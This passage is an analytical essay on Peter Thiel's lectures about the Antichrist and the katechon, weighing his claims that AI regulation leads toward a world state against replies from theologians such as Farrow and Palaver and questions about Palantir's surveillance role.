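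People concerned with AI risk also seem to worry about tyranny. One commenter on *EA as Antichrist* objects that effective altruists have long worried about lasting totalitarianism in China. Another says Elon Musk helped create OpenAI because he feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would become an AI dictator. Even Bostrom, whom Thiel has repeatedly called the Antichrist, seems to share some of Thiel's concern. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a listener's summary of a podcast in which Bostrom worries that a fearful herd mentality could lead people to crush AI and lose its benefits.

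### The "legionnaires of the Antichrist"

In his first San Francisco lecture, on 15 September 2025, Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). In earlier centuries, he said, the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist. By the second lecture, Reason reports, he was calling Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. The term "legionnaires" implies that they prepare the way for a tyrant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes Thiel to mean that they do so unwittingly. Yudkowsky is an odd choice of enemy because Thiel once funded him, according to the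 headline of Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

The description fits Yudkowsky best, because he wants a worldwide ban backed by force. But he wants to stop only one line of research, through agreements between states, and Thiel's phrase "all science" obscures this difference. During Thiel's visit to Rome, the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire*, quoted in Fortune (2026), complained that his Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Saying that the people who propose a rule serve the Antichrist also makes it hard to discuss whether the rule is a good one.

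### From a treaty to a world state

Thiel moves too quickly from global governance, which can be as narrow as a treaty on one subject, to a government over everyone. In Nashville he presented AI regulation as a step towards one world government, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. None of the proposals under discussion that autumn would give anyone coercive power over the whole world. Barack Obama wanted the Democrats to have a plan for AI, and Pope Leo XIV wanted companies to build ethical limits into their models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had asked the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

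Finance is a stronger example for Thiel of governance that grows gradually. In San Francisco he described a system of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complained that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money". *EA as Antichrist* quotes a similar point about medicine and nuclear power, where much of the world defers to American regulators. Rules can reach almost everyone without anyone voting for a world government. But these rules still depend on separate states, which can stop cooperating.

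An AI treaty would come close to a world state if it had its own armed force, forbade members to leave and allowed no country to stay outside. A limit on AI training that the United States and China could each abandon would meet none of these conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal comes closer because members would threaten force against countries that refuse to join, but that force would still belong to separate governments.

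Thiel accepts some treaties. In the Hoover Institution interview he says that countries should perhaps negotiate trade agreements, as long as the negotiators don't believe in free trade and hold out for good terms. He could give the same advice about AI. *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023) is an existential-risk researcher's reply to Thiel's 2023 speech at the Oxford Union. One can agree with its title and still want governments to have limited powers.

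Thiel has also made a different argument against regulating AI. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that at a festival there in 2026, he accused the pope of inadvertently working for the Chinese communists by calling for regulation. This argument assumes that China would remain a rival outside the rules. A world state could still follow if China went on to conquer everyone else, but it would result from a Chinese victory rather than a shared fear of AI.

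### "Peace and safety" and the false dilemma

Thiel calls "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's warning of sudden destruction in 1 Thessalonians 5:3, the slogan of the Antichrist, but the verse does not mention the Antichrist. *EA as Antichrist* explains that, on the usual interpretation, most people will think all is well and the Day of the Lord will surprise them. The post compares the verse to Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets promise peace and dismiss warnings of invasion. On that reading, the people who warn about AI resemble Jeremiah, and the verse better describes anyone who says there is nothing to fear.

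Thiel could reply that people will say "peace and safety" once the Antichrist rules them and they feel secure. That reading would combine the verse with the passage about the man of lawlessness in Paul's second letter. But in that passage, the man of lawlessness deceives people with false signs and wonders, and Paul doesn't mention fear of a catastrophe bringing him to power.

Thiel and Wolfe replace the question "One world or none?" with "Antichrist or Armageddon?", and in their account the Christian answers "Neither". Thiel prefers this wording because both options sound bad, which encourages people to look for a third. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls it a false dilemma. He argues that the biblical answer can only be "both", because the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there.

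Farrow is right about the biblical sequence, and Thiel partly concedes it when he says that the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon may follow anyway. But Farrow's objection doesn't show that governments must choose between tyranny and destruction. Thiel says that he is not a Calvinist and that people can still shape history. His hope of avoiding both tyranny and destruction is reasonable as politics, though he can't present it as Paul's or John's teaching.

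### Thiel's investments

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Thiel's company Palantir sells data analysis to governments, and he has backed dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg attributes this portrait of a regulator to the July 2026 essay in First Things, but it comes from Thiel's lectures. In the essay, Thiel and Wolfe attack Hans Küng, a Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a global ethic as a basis for peace. They don't mention AI regulation or legionnaires of the Antichrist there.

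Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't make his premises false. A stake in AI also doesn't determine someone's view of regulation, since Amodei, Altman and Musk all run AI companies and all supported a slower pace. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel has argued against regulation for thirty years on political and economic grounds. This suggests that the theology came after the conclusion, though Thiel may sincerely believe both.

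Palantir raises a harder question about whether Thiel is consistent. Farrow complains of total surveillance by companies like Palantir, and Reason mentions that the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use its technology. Thiel argues that a world state would have to watch everyone. If so, companies that build surveillance tools for governments make such a state easier to run, whatever their founders intend. Those founders could then be legionnaires of the Antichrist without knowing it, as Yudkowsky could be.

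## What Thiel thinks holds the world state back, and the theologians' replies

Thiel thinks fear of catastrophe pushes people towards a world state, and he uses the katechon to explain why nobody has built one yet. He described it most fully to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology* (2024), as a "mysterious force" that holds back "the totalitarian one-world state".

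This reverses the oldest interpretation of Paul. Tertullian thought an empire held back the Antichrist, but Thiel's restrainer prevents an empire. Paul's villain is also a man of lawlessness, whereas Bartlett points out in Genealogies of Modernity that Thiel's brings an excess of law. Thiel is closer to Schmitt's note of June 1948, in which the restrainer does not seek a centralised unity of the world.

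On this definition, rules that limit AI are not the katechon, even though they hold something back. Thiel suggested to Cowen that the Antichrist comes to power "by acting as a katechon", that is, by offering to hold back a disaster. He gave Greta Thunberg's campaign against climate change as an example.

### How Thiel came to the idea

Thiel encountered René Girard's ideas at Stanford, where Girard taught. Girard argued that people learn what to want by imitating each other, so they come to want the same things and become rivals. When the rivalry threatens to tear the group apart, killing a scapegoat restores a limited peace. People later justify the killing with myths and renew the peace with sacrifices. According to Girard, the Bible reveals that such victims are innocent, and societies therefore slowly lose their old protection against their own violence.

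In *The Straussian Moment* (2007), Thiel used this theory to ask how the West should defend itself after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Schmitt would have told it to recognise its enemy and fight with equal conviction. Thiel thought this would destroy what the West was defending, because people come to resemble the enemies they fight. He then considered Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who believed that great writers hide dangerous truths from the public and accepted that even a just society needs spies. While explaining Strauss's position, Thiel suggested that Echelon, the secret coordination of intelligence services, was a better path than the United Nations to "a truly global pax Americana".

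Thiel uses the word "katechon" once in his 2007 essay. He writes that Strauss's project tries to preserve the katechon but instead hastens the end, because people who know the violent truth about their society can no longer defend it without reservations. He ends with a Christian statesman who sides with peace "in every close case", although there is no formula for deciding which cases are close. A commentary in The European Conservative (2024) suggests that such a statesman might at least restrain limitless violence. So Thiel was mainly worried about violence in 2007, but by 2024 he was at least as worried about a state that promises to end it.

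Arc and Farrow both report that Thiel first came to know Schmitt's work through Wolfgang Palaver, who seems to have introduced him to it as a critic of Schmitt. Palaver writes in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) that he came across the katechon while working on Schmitt at Stanford in 1991 and 1992, and lectured on it in 1994 because a colleague thought nobody knew the subject. He says Girard and Thiel took it up later.

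Girard's influence on Thiel's politics is harder to establish. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* calls the suggestion that Girard's theory caused Thiel's right-wing views unconvincing. The theory does explain Thiel's fear that the katechon will turn into its opposite.

### Claudius, anti-communism and the United States

Thiel's earliest candidate for the restrainer is the emperor Claudius, who held Nero back until Nero succeeded him. The dates fit if Paul wrote the letter in the early 50s, when Claudius was emperor. Both men were Roman emperors, and Thiel uses them to show how much a restrainer can resemble what it restrains.

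Thiel's main candidate for the katechon is anti-communism between 1949 and 1989. He told Cowen that neither a single country nor a "libertarian debating society" could have stopped communism. Anti-communism was violent, hard to justify morally and "not really that Christian", but it gave people with little else in common a shared enemy. Thiel's example is Ronald Reagan's coalition of free-market libertarians, defence hawks and social conservatives. He imagines a millionaire, a general and a priest at dinner and wonders what they could have talked about besides communism. In the Hoover Institution interview he also names Christian democracy, the movement behind many of western Europe's moderate conservative parties after the war.

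The anti-communists had only wanted to keep others from controlling the world, so they could have stopped when they won in 1989. Instead, Thiel says, anti-communism became President George H. W. Bush's "new world order." Schmitt's emperor was supposed to lay down his crown when his task was done, but in Thiel's account the Americans kept their power.

Thiel gives anti-communism too much credit, because communist states also restrained each other. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers were fighting on their border. Both governments wanted world communism but could not agree on who should lead it, so a communist world state was never as close as the ideology implied.

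The United States is Thiel's most important candidate today, and he thinks it could be either the katechon or the Antichrist. When Robinson asked him about his earlier remark that America was an obvious candidate for the Antichrist, he replied that it was "a natural candidate for both". A world state would need military, financial and ideological power, and America has more of all three than any other country. He calls it "ground zero" both of globalisation and of the resistance to bad globalisation. He says American presidential elections matter so much because the president may be the katechon or a type of Antichrist.

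The two roles are compatible, because a country strong enough to stop every would-be world ruler may also be strong enough to become one. But Thiel gives American voters no way to tell which role a president is playing.

Thiel also warns against settling on an answer. "You can't identify it with an institution", he told Cowen. Conservatives have long warned against immanentizing the eschaton, or trying to build heaven on earth through politics, and Thiel said that one shouldn't immanentize the katechon either. Bartlett attributes this passage to Thiel's interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, but it comes from the conversation with Cowen. Thiel bases his warning on Girard's theory that opponents imitate each other, so "there's always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist".

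This is good advice, but it leaves the concept with little practical use, since nobody can support a restrainer without first deciding who it is. Thiel partly admitted this when he told Cowen that the katechon is "somewhat useful" and that he "wouldn't put too much weight on it". Critics who treat it as the foundation of his politics give it more weight than he did.

### Is a restrainer needed at all?

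Cowen suggested a simpler explanation, that a divided world survives because people muddle through. He thought the katechon might be Thiel's substitute for muddling through. He thought disorder was the greater danger, because he could hardly imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling a substantial part of the Middle East.

Thiel replied that he would have agreed just after the 2001 attacks, when he expected terrorism all over the world. Instead, the Patriot Act widened the American government's surveillance powers, and there was "incredible tracking of money flows". But this shows governments gaining power over people, whereas a world state also requires one government to gain power over the others. Cowen's examples are stronger on that point.

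Thiel also objects that people who expect to muddle through stop thinking. He blames this attitude for the belief that trade with China would work out well without anyone attending to the details. He is right that the survival of separate states so far doesn't guarantee that they will last. Still, their unwillingness to obey each other isn't mysterious, and it explains a good deal of why they have survived.

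### Technology as the restrainer

Neither of Thiel's essays with Sam Wolfe in First Things mentions the katechon, but Farrow finds one in the first essay and calls it "the tech bro". On his reading, entrepreneurs restrain the Antichrist by keeping technology moving too fast for any world government to capture. He admits he has "innovated a little" in putting it this way.

The ending of the 2025 *First Things* essay supports him. The Christian who refuses both Antichrist and Armageddon prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". The essay also praises a scientist in the comic *One Piece* who tells the public about technology that the World Government has suppressed. In the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel gives an argument that would make technology a restrainer. Without growth, he says, people can gain only at each other's expense, so they become nastier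 and politics becomes more totalitarian.

The rest of the essay fits Farrow's reading less well. Thiel and Wolfe interpret Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* as the story of a research college whose submarines and aircraft will let the Antichrist conquer the world. Farrow acknowledges that technology in the essay helps both sides, but he doesn't mention that the essay's most successful entrepreneur, the billionaire industrialist in *Watchmen*, is a type of Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe put their hope in inventions that a world government can't control, which is narrower than trusting the people who own technology companies.

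Farrow's deeper objection doesn't depend on this reading. He argues that the lust for power, and the lawlessness it feeds on, are what need restraining, and that this is a spiritual and moral task before it is a technological one. Instead of Thiel's view, he recommends prudence that takes human sinfulness seriously, obedience to God's commandments, and a Catholic balance between local responsibility and solidarity. His argument explains why competition alone doesn't make ambitious people good, but competition may still limit the damage they do, because a rival can stop someone whose conscience hasn't.

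Farrow goes too far when he says that Christ seems to stand for chaos in Thiel and Wolfe's scheme. The two men identify the hero of *One Piece* with Christ and the head of its World Government with the Antichrist, and they want the hero to win.

### Does Palantir restrain a world state or equip one?

Palantir is the hardest case for Thiel's concept. Bartlett lists the CIA, the American immigration agency ICE, and the armed forces of the United States and other countries among its customers. If its software helps America and its allies stop China from dominating Asia, several independent powers remain, and by Thiel's definition Palantir has helped restrain a world state.

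The same software can help a government watch its own people. Farrow has a friend in the police who worries that Palantir's influence over daily police work is eroding confidentiality and officers' discretion. Farrow also thinks Thiel would accept America becoming more like China in order to restrain it, as long as entrepreneurs stay free. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* argues that Thiel uses the Antichrist to draw attention away from the spread of private intelligence companies inside the state. Even if this claim about his motives were true, it would not settle what the software does.

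When Douthat raised this problem, Thiel answered, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." By his own account of the katechon, that answer isn't enough, because the anti-communists didn't think they were building a new world order either.

Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, defends Thiel's lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Under the post, a reader asks whether any tool has ever been more useful for global governance than Palantir. A reply concedes that it looks that way at first, but says that Palantir prevents far more authoritarianism than it enables and that its founding purpose was libertarian. The first claim would be a good defence if someone could show it, for instance by naming attacks that Palantir helped stop and that would otherwise have led to harsher laws. The founding purpose is weaker evidence, because a government that buys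 the software can use it for other purposes.

Thiel's view of surveillance has changed. In *The Straussian Moment* he wrote that the 2001 attacks "inexorably demanded more security at the expense of less freedom", and he called the civil liberties movement an anachronism. In 2024 he told Cowen that the surveillance that followed was a sign that the world was moving towards the Antichrist's "peace and safety". Palantir, founded in 2003, fits his earlier view better.

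So Palantir's software can protect a state's independence from other states while weakening its citizens' independence from the state itself. Which effect matters more depends on whether courts and legislatures can limit how the state uses the software, and on whether the state stops using it when the foreign danger has passed.

### Palaver: no holy empires

Palaver bases his reply to Thiel on a distinction between the sacred, which humans create through scapegoating, and the holy, which comes from a God who rejects violence. He places the katechon with the sacred because it uses violence to limit violence.

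Palaver therefore thinks that Thiel's slogan is confused. It makes sense to warn politicians against trying to build heaven, because heaven belongs to God, but the katechon was never heavenly. It is an ordinary human power with a false aura of holiness, which Palaver wants the church to strip away. He credits Thiel with seeing how easily the restrainer could become the Antichrist, and in practice they agree that nobody should treat a state as holy.

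Russia shows the danger of treating a state as the katechon. In March 2024 a council chaired by Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, declared the war against Ukraine a "holy war" and named Russia as the katechon that protects the world from globalism and from a West "fallen into Satanism". A government that believes this has little reason to negotiate. Thiel's warning against identifying the katechon with an institution applies to Russia as much as Palaver's does.

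They disagree about what should take the katechon's place. Palaver accuses Thiel of a "Constantinian temptation", named after the first Roman emperor to support Christianity, and cites the Christian statesman of *The Straussian Moment* among his evidence. Even more telling is Thiel's earlier admission to Robinson that part of him still preferred "the Christianity of Constantine", though he called Mother Teresa a greater saint than Constantine.

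Word on Fire's *René Girard* is more sympathetic to Thiel. It cites his warnings about a "Caesar-Papist fusion", a union of political and religious power, to argue against Catholics who want the church to have public authority over politics. Thiel may want Christian rulers and still fear a ruler who controls the church. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* is also sympathetic, and credits Thiel's lectures with showing how envy drives the crises Girard described. But if envy is the root cause of those crises, a political restrainer can treat only its effects.

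Girard himself moved in that direction. He thought societies still needed some restraining force, but in the French edition of *I See Satan Fall Like Lightning* he wrote that the end is delayed "perhaps above all" by individuals who renounce violence and retaliation. Palaver finds it strange that the English translation omits this sentence. Palaver also draws on Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis executed. Bonhoeffer thought the state keeps order and is never free of guilt, while the church has the separate task of preaching Christ and calling rulers to change their ways.

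Palaver wants nations to give up some of their sovereignty without merging into one state. He borrows Pope Francis's image of a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, in which each people keeps its own character. This is an attractive alternative to a world of rival empires, and it rebuts the assumption that international cooperation must end in a world state. But Palaver doesn't explain what would happen if a powerful country refused to join or attacked its neighbours. Bonhoeffer would answer that states may use force to limit evil, which makes the state a restrainer again, though nobody has to worship it.

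### The dispute with Catholics

Thiel took his argument to Palaver's university on 19 and 20 August 2025, the dates given in the library record for *Discussing the Antichrist and Katechon in Innsbruck with Peter Thiel* (2025). The Austrian magazine *Falter*, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, reported that he had prepared four confidential four-hour lectures for about twenty theologians. University officials stressed afterwards that he had asked for the meeting and paid for it himself.

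Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026 caused a bigger dispute. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, responded with an essay whose English title asks whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Yuin Labs' *Termites* explains that the original title made an allusion that the translation lost, and that the essay is a serious argument, not a call for punishment. The heresy Benanti had in mind was political, an offence against "the liberal consensus".

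Thiel has been blunt about recent popes. He told Cowen that his two-word rebuttal to Roman Catholicism was "Pope Francis", and he later accused Leo XIV of inadvertently helping the Chinese communists. His printed answer to the dispute in Rome, the July 2026 essay with Wolfe in First Things, is more careful. Thiel mentions the priest who wondered about burning him, notes that the priest had not attended, and moves on to Pope Benedict XVI without naming Leo.

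Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict believed he was living in the end times but hinted at it for decades and did not say so plainly until after he resigned, when almost nobody was listening. They consider his silence a great error. Their best evidence is a 2015 letter in which he wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding" and a 2018 interview in which he said that modern society was formulating an "anti-Christian creed". These quotations show that a Catholic can discuss the Antichrist without being a crank, but they don't answer Benanti's charge, which was about Thiel's politics.

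They also give little support to the idea of a political restrainer. In the letter, Benedict says that "we can only pray" for strong shepherds to defend the church, and in the interview he again asks for prayers. In 1969 he had already predicted a smaller and more spiritual church, "not presuming upon a political mandate". Benedict is the pope Thiel most admires, but he is closer to Palaver than to Thiel on what Christians should do about the Antichrist.
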